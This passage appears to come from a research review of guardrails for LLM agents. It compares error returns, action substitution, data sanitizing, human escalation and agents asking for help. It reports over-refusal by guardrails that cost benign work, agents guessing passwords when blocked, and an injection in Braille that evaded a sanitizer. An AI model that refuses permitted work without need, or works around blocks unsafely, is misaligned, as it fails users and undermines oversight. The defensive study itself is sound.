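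The extra computation needed to let an agent revise its actions depends a great deal on how the gate checks them. Reddy and colleagues' checks use no tokens of their own, and *AgentGuard* raised the mean cost of a run by only 2.5%, from 15.8 to 16.2 cents. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate gate, in which a language model predicts the consequences of each action and the agent must revise any action that the gate blocks. Token use per task rose from about 135,000 to 850,000 on a benchmark of digital workflows, and from about 45,000 to 141,000 on household tasks in a simulator. These totals include the predictions as well as the agent's revisions, so they don't measure the effect of retries alone. Completion on the digital tasks barely changed for one of the four agent models and fell by one to eight points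 for the others.

### The wording of the refusal

A refusal can return only a code, or it can state the rule that the action broke and suggest an alternative. Reddy and colleagues always gave the agent a reason, and they acknowledge that some of their gain may come from this information rather than from the block. Comparisons of gates seldom vary the message, even though it is the only part of an error return that the agent can use.

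Sankar and colleagues compared two versions of the message their gate returned when it blocked a call. One reported only that the call had not run. The other also included the broken rule and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm the exchange. The fuller message reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, as agents repeated themselves less. The share of denied actions that an agent later carried out after meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Completion rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

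The results for individual models are even noisier. Four of the five did better with the fuller message, while the largest fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. In most of the tasks that the largest model solved only with bare refusals, nothing was refused in the run with the fuller message, so the message can't explain those failures.

Xu and Wu (2026) found a much stronger effect for ordinary tool failures in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*. They replayed tasks up to a chosen tool call, made that call fail, and let five recent OpenAI models continue from the same point with different error texts. The table gives the average percentage of runs in which the agent still completed that part of the task.

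| Cause of the failure | "Operation failed" | Cause only | Cause and a tool call that repairs it | Cause and a step the agent cannot take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing required field | 86% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Expired login | 61% | 82% | 84% | 45% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 53% | 0% |
| Rate limit | 59% | 5% | 88% | 8% |

The error text made almost no difference when the mistake was in the agent's own call, because the agent could see what to fix. The text mattered when the problem was outside the call, as it is with many policy refusals. More information did not always help. Agents often retried and succeeded when told only that an operation had failed, but they nearly always stopped when told that they had hit a rate limit.

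When the login had expired, an error message that suggested an unusable fix was worse than one that suggested none. The agents had a login tool but no terminal, and one version of the message told them to run a terminal command. GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the five models, recovered in 75% of runs when the message gave only the cause and in 6% when it added the command. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models follow written instructions more literally. If so, a refusal message that works well with one model could make agents fail more tasks after an upgrade, even if the gate and its policy stay the same.

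The missing-permission case is the closest to a gate's refusal, but in the experiment, logging in again restored the permission, so there was always a legitimate fix to suggest. A gate's designer can suggest an alternative only if the policy permits one and the gate can identify it. For the accountant email, a useful message would direct the agent to the client portal. If there is no portal, the most useful message would be an instruction to ask the employee to send the email herself.

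In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) count stopping as the correct response to a permission error. Their guidance tells the agent that retrying won't help and that it should explain the problem to the user. A benchmark that checks only task completion would count the same response as a failure. They also cite an earlier experiment, *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, in which feedback that named admissible alternatives raised the number of repaired tasks from 14 to 36 out of 50 for one model.

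The position of the error message in the conversation can matter too. Woo and colleagues tested software that leaves the failed call in place, then adds a message in the user's turn that repeats the error and gives a sentence of guidance. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success on visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. The gain can't be attributed to position alone, because the guidance changed too. A second benchmark showed no measurable improvement.

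A more detailed refusal message could make it easier for an agent to get a violation past the gate. Sankar and colleagues had a language model review finished runs for policy breaches that their gate had missed. It flagged 5.6% of runs with bare refusals and 6.5% of runs with the fuller message, a difference well within chance. However, these were ordinary customer-service tasks, and an agent under an attacker's influence might make more use of the extra detail.

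Claude Code's refusals now fall somewhere between the two messages that Sankar and colleagues compared. According to Anthropic's documentation, the only reason the agent receives in most sessions is the name of the matched rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". Anthropic has published no comparison of this label with a fuller message, so the label's effect on task completion is unknown.

*What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) argues that a benchmark with fixed rejection messages measures the model and the messages together, and recommends that benchmarks publish the messages with their results. The same applies to comparing gates. If two gates block the same actions, but one returns only an error code and the other names a permitted alternative, a difference in completion may come from the text.

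## Replacing the forbidden action with a permitted one

Returning an error helps only if the agent can find another way to proceed, and Xu and Wu's agents often could not when they lacked a permission. A gate that substitutes a permitted action supplies the alternative itself, so the run continues. The agent doesn't have to interpret a refusal or use turns on a second attempt, and it has less reason to give up.

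The gate may also choose a better alternative than the agent would, because whoever writes the company's policy knows that it permits uploads to the client portal, while the agent has to infer this from a refusal. But someone has to specify a replacement for each rule or build software that can work one out.

Researchers have tried three designs, which would handle the accountant email differently. The gate itself could save the email as a draft. It could instead tell the agent to revise its plan and use the portal. Or software between the agent and its tools could remove the salaries from the payroll sheet before the agent reads it, so no later email can leak them.

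### Corrective actions compared with blocking

Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, tested a gate that can take actions itself. Their system, Veer, protects agents that use websites with dark patterns, which are designs that steer visitors into things they didn't ask for. For example, if a shop automatically adds a warranty to the cart, an agent asked to check out would buy the warranty too. A gate that blocks the checkout also prevents the purchase the user wanted.

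Before each action, Veer uses a language model to predict what the action would commit the user to, and compares this with the user's original instruction. If the user didn't authorize the result, Veer specifies what has to change on the page and which parts of the agent's progress to keep. It plans all the corrective clicks before making any of them, then checks the page after each click. For example, if the cart contains a warranty the user didn't authorize, Veer removes it, and the agent can then take over again and check out.

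Yang and colleagues measured how much the corrective actions contribute by replacing them with plain blocking and keeping Veer's other components. They tested both versions on the same 88 task and dark-pattern combinations from TrickyArena, a benchmark of manipulative websites, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. In the table, harm means that the dark pattern succeeded. The figures for the undefended agent are calculated from totals in the paper.

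| Version | Task done, no harm | Task done, harm | Task not done, no harm | Task not done, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 53 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Veer with blocking only | 44 | 1 | 34 | 9 |
| Veer with corrective actions | 75 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

The agent completed 71 tasks with no defense, 45 with blocking and 76 with corrective actions. Harmful outcomes fell from 26 with no defense to 10 with blocking and 4 with corrective actions. The gap of 31 safe completions between corrective actions and blocking is much too large to be chance. Blocking also produced fewer safe completions than no defense, but that smaller difference could be noise. Few other experiments compare two enforcement responses this directly.

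The paper does not make clear whether the corrective actions outperformed a halt or an error return. The blocking version, with which the agent completed 45 tasks, rejects the action without correcting the page, but the paper does not specify whether the agent can then propose another. VIGIL, another defense in the same experiments, sends rejected actions back to the agent for replanning. With VIGIL, the agent completed 63 tasks, 52 of them safely. This suggests that substitution would have a smaller advantage over an ordinary error return, but VIGIL also differs from Veer in which actions it rejects.

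The corrections can't explain the whole gap either. Yang and colleagues count 21 runs in which the full system planned a correction, apparently among these 88. Even if blocking had lost all 21 tasks, at least ten of the 31 lost completions would remain unexplained. The agent's results may vary between runs, or the blocking version may have flagged actions in runs where the full system did not. Veer could also take up to eight actions of its own on top of the agent's limit of 30.

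A partial correction can lead to more harm than blocking the action. In one variant, Veer could make only one corrective click before returning control to the agent. The agent completed more tasks than under blocking (60), but more runs also ended in harm (13, compared with 10). Some corrections take several dependent steps, such as turning off two settings and then saving the change, so a single click may leave the original settings in force.

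Substitution also can't complete a task that has no permitted version. In 90 of the 315 cases in WebDecept, a shopping benchmark, the price changes before checkout or a fake page replaces the real one, and the benchmark specifies no safe way to finish. The undefended agent completed 37 of these tasks, all with the harmful outcome. With Veer, it completed none. In the other 225 cases, Veer raised the number of completed tasks from 113 to 129.

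All of these tests used manipulative pages, so they don't measure how often Veer would make an unwanted correction on an honest site. For example, an agent buying a present might select gift wrapping that the user would like but didn't mention, and Veer could remove it.

### Telling the agent how to revise its plan

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) presents TRIAD, a guardrail unrelated to the architecture of the same name in *The Verifier Tax*. TRIAD gives one of three verdicts on each proposed action. "Proceed" lets the action run, while "refuse" makes the agent write a refusal and ends the task. "Update" returns an explanation of the problem, and the agent gets up to three attempts to propose a revised action, each of which TRIAD checks. An update is an error return with detailed advice, because TRIAD doesn't carry out any action itself.

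The researchers trained a model with 9 billion parameters to give these verdicts. In its training examples, the correct verdict is an update when an attacker has contaminated a legitimate task and a refusal when the user's own request is harmful. They then tested the model on Agent Security Bench, which combines 51 benign tasks with 40 attacker instructions. The table shows averages over four agent models for the tests in which the attacker's instruction is in a tool's output.

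| Version | User's task completed | Attack succeeded | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 41.5% | 69.0% | 3.6% |
| TRIAD with the untrained model | 26.5% | 5.4% | 53.2% |
| TRIAD with the trained model | 72.7% | 7.8% | 16.1% |

The trained guardrail preserved far more of the users' work than the untrained one, but slightly more attacks succeeded. The paper reports that when the same 51 tasks were run without an attack, the agent did nearly as well with the trained guardrail as it did without a guardrail.

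The second benchmark, AgentHarm, gives a less favorable result for benign work. It contains harmful and benign requests, and scores benign tasks by how much of the work the agent completes. With the trained guardrail, the average benign score across the four agents fell from 86.5 to 75.8, and refusals rose from 1.6% to 15.6%. Among the tasks that agents didn't refuse, the score hardly changed, from 87.7 to 86.5, so nearly all the lost work was in refused tasks. In those tasks, the guardrail may have chosen "refuse", or the agent may have given up after an "update".

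None of the paper's ablations separates the effect of "update" from that of "refuse". The comparison with the untrained model comes closest, but training also changed which actions the guardrail flagged and what feedback it gave. A cleaner test would keep the trained model and treat every "update" as a "refuse". The paper reports that 93.4% of 1,885 updates were resolved after one revision, but a revision that ends in a refusal also counts as resolved. For one agent model, the checks and revisions raised the average time per step from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds.

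### Cleaning the data between agent and tool

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, use language models to filter what goes into and comes out of a tool. The Minimizer strips the agent's request of information the tool doesn't seem to need. The Sanitizer removes suspicious instructions from the tool's output before the agent reads it. Both process every call they cover, whereas a gate changes something only when it flags a problem. The table gives their results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, alongside the ProtectAI injection detector from the original AgentDojo experiments.

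| Defense | Benign tasks completed | Attacked tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 67.7% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0.0% |

The Sanitizer raises task completion by 19 percentage points in attacked runs but lowers it by 15 points in benign runs, although the paper describes it as "preserving task performance". With both components in place, benign completion falls by almost 25 points. That is close to the loss expected if each component spoiled tasks independently, which would leave about 57% of tasks completed.

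Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the Minimizer's losses to its removing information that the task needed. In their published procedure, the agent receives only the cleaned result of the call, with no notice that the Minimizer changed its request. If the Minimizer removed the revenue figures from a message to the accountant, the agent could tell the employee that it had sent them.

Cleaning the data still preserved more benign work than the detector, which aborted the agent instead. The difference was larger on τ-bench, where the agent completed 6.9% of benign tasks with a detector and 59.1% with the Sanitizer. But the detector is a small classifier and the Sanitizer is a large language model, so better detection probably explains some of the difference. The agent also completed more benign τ-bench tasks with the Sanitizer than the 51.7% it completed without a defense, and the paper doesn't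 explain why. On Agent Security Bench, the Sanitizer lowered the benign completion rate from 72.8% to 64.3%.

The near-zero attack success rates also need qualification, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves argue that the benchmarks' attacks are too weak. They got an injection past the Sanitizer in one AgentDojo travel task by writing it in Braille.

### When a replacement can only help

Ray gives a formal condition for when substitution is at least as good as blocking. If $u$ is the sequence of actions carried out so far, a replacement $a'$ is *prefix-safe* when $u$ followed by $a'$ still complies with the policy. It isn't enough for $a'$ to be harmless on its own.

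For example, suppose a company caps transfers to any one supplier at $1,000 a day, and the agent has already sent $700. The agent then proposes another $500. If the gate reduces this to $400, the day's total reaches $1,100 and breaks the rule, even though a $400 transfer would be allowed on its own. Reducing it to $300 is prefix-safe. The gate must then record the $300 it sent rather than the $500 the agent proposed, or its later decisions will be wrong.

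Being permitted doesn't make a replacement useful, so Ray adds an assumption about its cost. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the gate objects to a compliant action, and count each false block as a loss of 1. If a prefix-safe replacement is always available and costs at most $\ell$, where $\ell$ is between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{expected loss with substitution}\le \ell\alpha\le\alpha=\text{expected loss with blocking}.$$

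Suppose the gate wrongly flags 0.4% of compliant actions, and the employee loses a quarter as much when an email is saved as a draft as when it is blocked. Substitution then reduces the expected loss per compliant action from 0.4% to 0.1% of the loss from a blocked email.

The assumption that $\ell$ is at most 1 can easily fail. If the supplier rejects partial payments, sending $300 of a $500 bill is worse than sending nothing, because someone now has to recover the money. The $300 also uses up the day's allowance, so the gate would have to block payment of a smaller bill from the same supplier that it could otherwise have allowed. The inequality covers only a single decision and leaves out these later effects. Ray therefore warns that substitution does not necessarily improve every measure of task success.

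### Scoring a substituted action

Benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring $\ell$ because their scoring programs check for the action the user requested. After a halt, the work is usually undone, and the program correctly records a failure. After a substitution, the result resembles the requested work, and the program can wrongly record either a success or a failure.

Suppose the company's rule allows outside emails only if they have no attachments. The gate removes the third-quarter report and sends the rest of the message. A program that checks the accountant's inbox for a new email from the company records a success, even though the accountant didn't get the report the employee wanted him to have.

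Suppose the gate instead uploads the report to the client portal, which automatically sends the accountant two messages, one announcing the upload and one with a link. He opens the report, and the employee is satisfied. But a program that requires exactly one new message in the accountant's inbox records a failure.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found this kind of check in AgentDojo. In one Slack task, the agent has to summarize an article and send the summary to a colleague. The run passes only if the colleague's inbox contains exactly one more message than before, so an extra message fails it even if the summary arrived. After they corrected such checks and moved injections that had overwritten information needed for the task, measured completion under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. They don't say how much of the increase came from the scoring changes.

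Agent Security Bench can err in the other direction. According to Bhagwatkar and colleagues, its tools return fixed responses whatever the agent asks, and its original scoring checks only whether the agent called the expected tools. A gate could therefore replace the contents of a request with something useless and the run would still pass. The TRIAD experiments also required the calls to be in the right order, but their completion figures are still based on tool calls rather than results.

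Veer's results depend on a similar judgment. Its 42 corrective actions included turning off 20 settings and declining 12 offers or requests for consent. The benchmark treats the avoided outcomes as harmful, which is reasonable for a hidden warranty, but some users might have wanted to keep a setting that Veer turned off.

A benchmark could show how much its results depend on these judgments by reporting runs with substitutions separately. If an agent completes 70 of 100 benign tasks without substitution, and the gate substitutes an action in another 20, benign utility is between 70% and 90%. Someone who knows what the users wanted would have to review those 20 runs to narrow the range.

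## Asking a human to decide

If the gate escalates an action, someone who knows what the user wanted can judge it before it takes effect instead of after the run. Halting, refusing and replacing offer no way to lift a false block, but a person can approve the accountant email, so the task is delayed rather than lost.

Escalation also makes it practical to use rules that are too broad but easy to write and check. Under the ban on emailing outsiders after the agent reads a confidential file, the employee can quickly see that the payroll sheet isn't attached and approve the email. Escalation helps most when false blocks repeatedly affect the same users, because someone whose work always requires a forbidden action can still finish it if a person approves the action each time.

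### Ten runs scored several ways

Suppose an agent attempts ten benign tasks in a benchmark where a gate escalates some actions but there is no human to ask. Six tasks finish without any escalation. Two more would finish if a human approved one action in each, and another would finish if a human approved four. The last would fail whatever a human decided, because the agent misunderstood the request. Without a gate, the agent would complete nine.

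| Assumption about the human | Tasks completed | Loss compared with no gate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers, so every escalation is a failure | 6 | 30 points |
| Approves one action per task at most | 8 | 10 points |
| Approves each action with 90% probability, and a refusal ends the task | 8.5 on average | about 5 points |
| Approves everything | 9 | none |

Every row uses the same agent, gate and policy. The first assumption fits an agent that works overnight with nobody on call, so escalation has the same effect as a halt. The last fits a user who is at the screen and knows exactly what she asked for. Under the last assumption the loss falls to zero, but the score doesn't count the six approvals she had to give.

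### Counting approvals as well as completions

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that published comparisons mix these assumptions. It studies information-flow control, a type of gate that labels each piece of data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. The labels carry over to anything the agent derives from the data. One rule permits a consequential action only if the agent chose it without having read untrusted data. Another permits the agent to send data only to people allowed to read it.

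If the labels and policies are right, a prompt injection cannot get a forbidden action past such a gate. But the gate also flags legitimate work. An agent carrying out a to-do list from an email must read the email first, and its later actions then break the rule. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier work in which these deterministic policies lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

They object that this work compared a gated agent with no human to ask and an ungated agent whose every action goes through. In products such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, the ungated agent has to ask the user before most consequential actions. The comparison therefore sets full autonomy against unlimited human oversight. Their first alternative is the task completion rate at a fixed number of approvals:

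$$\text{TCR@}k=\frac{\text{tasks completed with at most }k\text{ approvals each}}{\text{tasks run}}$$

TCR@0 counts every escalation as a failure, while TCR@∞ assumes the human always approves. The second measure, the human-in-the-loop load, is the total number of approvals across completed tasks. The table gives the paper's AgentDojo results with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. The last column divides the load by the number of completed tasks, assuming the evaluation covered all 97 tasks.

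| Agent | No approvals | At most one | Unlimited | Total approvals | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% | 48.2 | 0.8 |
| Asks only when the information-flow gate objects | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 32.4 | 0.5 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% | 18.8 | 0.3 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 | 0.2 |

In the second row, the gate lowers completion by 27 points or not at all, depending on the assumption about the human. One approval per task recovers 23 of the 27 points, so most of the affected tasks need only one approval.

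Kolluri and colleagues let every run continue and counted the forbidden actions afterwards, so the TCR@0 column also estimates the completion rate under a policy that halts a run at its first forbidden action. It may understate the completion rate under a policy that returns an error instead.

FIDES and Prudentia reduce the number of approvals by changing how the agent works. FIDES stores untrusted data in variables that the agent can pass to a tool without reading. Prudentia also tells the agent which rules apply and lets it ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains ten to-do items, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. But the user has to check the whole email for hidden instructions, and a mistake would affect all ten actions.

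The total load can be a misleading measure of autonomy, because it falls when an agent completes fewer tasks. With GPT-4o, FIDES needed 7.8 approvals, compared with 39.4 for the plain information-flow gate, but it completed only 56.3% of tasks with unlimited approvals, compared with 72.2% for the gate. The load also leaves out failed runs. In most of these, the agent kept proposing actions that broke the policy, and a real user would have had to answer some of the resulting approval prompts before giving up. TCR@$k$ doesn't improve when an agent completes fewer tasks, but it also leaves out the prompts from failed runs.

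The argument about fair comparison also depends on people with ungated agents approving each action, and many don't. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. For those users, the right baseline is an ungated agent with no human oversight, and the full drop in completion measures what they would lose with an unattended gate.

### The price of an approval

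Approvals cost money even when they let the agent finish the task. Suppose a task needs five approvals, each takes 20 seconds, and the reviewer earns $60 an hour. The approvals take 100 seconds in total and add $1.67 to the cost of the task.

The cost of human approval depends mainly on how often the gate escalates an action. If it wrongly flags 0.4% of actions and escalates each of them, a 200-action run needs 0.8 approvals on average, which cost about 27 cents. That is a small cost compared with halting, which would end 55% of such runs if false blocks were random. If the gate escalates all 200 actions, the approvals cost $67 and take the reviewer more than an hour.

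Twenty seconds is a plausible length for a decision. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) timed 80 volunteers who made 960 decisions about an agent's proposed actions. The median decision took 16.3 seconds when the prompt gave only a short description and 38.6 seconds when it included a full log of what the agent had done. At these speeds, five approvals would cost between $1.36 and $3.22.

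At these prices, avoiding an approval prompt is worth a lot of computation. With GPT-4o, Prudentia cost about three to five cents more per AgentDojo task than the plain information-flow gate, the price of two or three seconds of the reviewer's time. If it completed as many tasks as the gate, it would pay for itself by avoiding one 20-second approval in every six to eleven tasks. But with GPT-4o and unlimited approvals, its completion rate was 11 percentage points lower.

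Reading time also excludes the time an agent waits for someone to see the prompt. If the prompt appears while the employee is at lunch, a 20-second decision holds up the run for an hour. The delay may not matter for a single email, but an overnight run that needs five approvals at unpredictable moments may still be waiting for the first one in the morning.

### How people answer the prompts

Real users come close to the simulated human who approves everything. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests they review plans more critically than single commands.

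Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to measure how carefully people review commands. Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed.

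The testers also became less vigilant, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop could be because people who click through prompts quickly may reach the fiftieth prompt more often. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized where the dangerous prompt appeared.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command couldn't damage anything they cared about. A developer might take more care with her own production database. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it published the study to support making auto mode the default.

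The study measured missed dangers, so it can't show whether escalation or the classifier preserves more benign work. It matters for benchmarks because Kolluri and colleagues assume a human who approves every legitimate action and stops every action that comes from an attack. A person who approves nearly everything will preserve benign work just as well as this ideal reviewer, but will also let most of the dangerous actions through.

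A more informative prompt can help reviewers. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were unsafe, and many of those looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. Twenty reviewers saw each version of the prompt.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
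|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers who saw more of the history approved fewer unsafe requests but took at least twice as long as those who saw only a short description. They also refused slightly more legitimate requests, but that difference could be due to chance. The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two rows could also be due to chance.

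These reviewers refused between 8% and 14% of legitimate requests, so people make false blocks too. If users refused at the same rates, and each refusal made the task fail, between 89% and 94% of 200-action runs would survive a gate with a random 0.4% false-block rate. That is about the same as the 92% that survive when the gate returns an error and the agent gets around about 90% of blocks. Users would probably refuse less often in ordinary use, because half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe and the tasks were someone else's. For example, an employee who has just asked the agent to email the accountant is unlikely to refuse that email.

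Too many prompts can lead users to turn them off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and 80 of them involve users who let the agent act without prompts because the alternative was to answer hundreds per session. In the survey of developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

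Letting users settle some decisions in advance can reduce the number of prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

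The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, and completion of the required actions stayed high. But the total time was not reliably lower once Yan included the time people spent setting the rules. Users chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Having fewer prompts did not make them more careful with the ones that remained, and the share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that approved each action.

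### When the agent asks for help itself

In all of these designs, the gate decides when to involve a human. An agent that receives an error can also make that decision itself, as Claude Code's agent does when it finds no safer route. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well coding agents judge when to ask in *Knowing When to Stop*. They took software repair tasks that an agent could solve and added obstacles, such as a source folder the agent had no permission to change. These obstacles came from the environment rather than a gate, but an agent that meets a permanent refusal faces much the same choice.

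Eight models attempted the tasks with and without a tool for handing over to a human. The version with the tool also included instructions on when to use it. Six of the obstacles were persistent barriers that only outside help could remove, and these gave 4,344 pairs of runs.

Without the tool, 33.5% of runs hit a limit, nearly always the 80-step maximum, compared with 6.6% with it. After seven or eight steps, the agents typically had enough evidence that they were stuck. In pairs where both runs reached that point, the agent made an average of 38.9 further tool calls without the tool and 17.5 with it. It tried something unsafe, such as guessing a password, in 3.9% of these runs without the tool and 0.7% with it.

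The effect varied greatly by model. The share of runs that hit a limit fell by 73 percentage points for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small coding model from Alibaba, used the tool in only a fifth of its runs and usually submitted unverified work instead.

The handover ended the run, so the tool prevented wasted effort but could not complete any blocked tasks. In a separate experiment by Chen and colleagues, a script removed the obstacle when Qwen3-Coder 30B asked for a human, and the agent continued. One version of the software also reminded the agent of the evidence that it was stuck and offered a partly completed request for help. The table covers 510 runs of each version, with five types of persistent barrier.

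| Version | Asked for help | Solved before help | Solved after help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover tool only | 16.3% | 0% | 7.6% |
| Handover tool and reminders | 42.5% | 0% | 21.8% |

Scoring the runs only up to the request for help would have shown no difference between the versions, although one solved nearly three times as many tasks as the other once help arrived. About half of the runs that received help succeeded, close to the agent's success rate when there was no obstacle. The script always fixed the problem immediately, but a busy colleague might not.

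An agent can also ask for help too early. In one condition, two calls failed and then everything worked normally. Agents with the handover tool handed 10 of these 816 runs to a human without having repaired anything, and all ten counted as failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra accounted for nine of them. In practice, a human could have told the agent to try again, so the lost tasks partly reflect the rule that a handover ends the run.

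How well a request is written affects how much of the human's time it takes. A language model that judged 3,149 of the requests rated 74% as giving the recipient enough information to act. Nearly all the others named the obstacle and the help needed but didn't fully explain what the agent had already done or checked. Someone taking over the task would have to work that out from the log.

### When a question is worth its cost

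DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a simple rule for when an agent should ask. Let $p$ be the probability that its decision is right, $c_w$ the cost of a wrong action and $c_\ell$ the cost of the human's time. If the human always gives the right answer, the agent should ask when $c_\ell<(1-p)\,c_w$, or equivalently when $p$ is below

$$\tau^*=1-\frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

If an approval costs 33 cents and a wrong email costs $10, the agent should ask unless it is at least 97% sure.

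One study tested eight models on yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. In the main tests, the prompt told the model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for cases of that kind. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would ask for help half the time. This threshold ranged from 53% to over 100%, which means some models asked for help in most cases even when they were very likely to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

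The models also misjudged their own accuracy. They were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, looked well calibrated on average, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points in some loan cases and overestimated it by as much as 27 points when judging whether comments were toxic. An agent like this would interrupt the user needlessly on some tasks and make avoidable mistakes on others.

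Telling the model how bad mistakes are can help. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking, and let it reason for longer, the share of its decisions that followed the rule rose from 65% to 87%. But these were single predictions with known penalties. An agent in the middle of a long task seldom has an accuracy figure to consult and may not know how much harm a mistake would do.

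The rule also assumes that the human's answer is right. Suppose instead that the human stops only a fraction $d$ of wrong actions and never refuses a right one. Asking is then worthwhile only when $p$ is below

$$1-\frac{c_\ell}{d\,c_w}.$$

With the costs from the email example, the confidence below which the agent should ask falls from 97% to about 75% at the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's testers. It falls to 33% at the testers' 5% rate after 50 or more prompts, so the agent should then ask only when it is probably wrong.

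## Whether agents recover after a block

Returning an error to a blocked agent preserves more benign work than halting it only if the agent then finishes its task. Almost no halted runs finish, so the advantage of returning an error is roughly the share of benign runs that are blocked multiplied by the share of those that recover. If 10% of benign runs are blocked and 80% of those recover, returning an error saves eight tasks in every hundred. If only 20% recover, it saves two, and the agents use extra tokens on eight runs that fail anyway.

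FORGE's recovery rates of 76.5% and 82.4% on τ²-bench suggest that the first case is realistic. The main evidence for the second is *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which reports that blocked agents seldom finish.

### Low recovery in *The Verifier Tax*

Sah and colleagues tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on all 165 tasks of τ-bench. Each model attempted every task three times in each of three setups, for 2,970 runs in all. In the first setup, the model simply called tools. In the second, the same model played three roles: a planner chose the next step, an actor proposed the action, and a verifier approved or rejected it. In the third, the verifier also received the policy rules for the domain. After a rejection, the actor received the verifier's reason and could try again, up to three times per turn.

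Sah and colleagues report recovery rates ranging from 21% on airline tasks to almost zero on retail tasks. Setups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. The researchers conclude that verifiers are good at spotting violations but agents can't work out a compliant alternative.

The recovery rates look less alarming next to the agents' ordinary completion rates. The table compares the setup with no verifier to the one with a verifier that had the policy rules.

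| Agent and domain | Completed without a verifier | Completed with the verifier | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 23.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 6.1% |

GPT-OSS-20B recovered in about 21% of blocked airline runs, but it completed only 23% of airline tasks when nothing blocked it, so most of the blocked runs would probably have failed anyway. Across both setups with a verifier, agents completed 21.3% of runs with neither a rejection nor a tool error, and 18.7% of runs with rejections but no tool errors. This 2.6-point difference may overstate the effect of a rejection, because harder tasks probably lead to more rejections.

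The evidence for the near-zero figure is even weaker. The figure comes from a narrower measure that counts only what the paper calls safety rejections. GPT-OSS-20B had three of these in the retail domain, and none of the three runs succeeded. In the airline domain, the model recovered from 32% of 25 rejections on the same measure.

The experiment also has a rule that could inflate recovery. If the verifier rejects three proposals in one turn, the last one goes through anyway, so a run can count as recovered after carrying out a rejected action. This hardly affected the results, because only 28 runs reached the limit and one of them succeeded.

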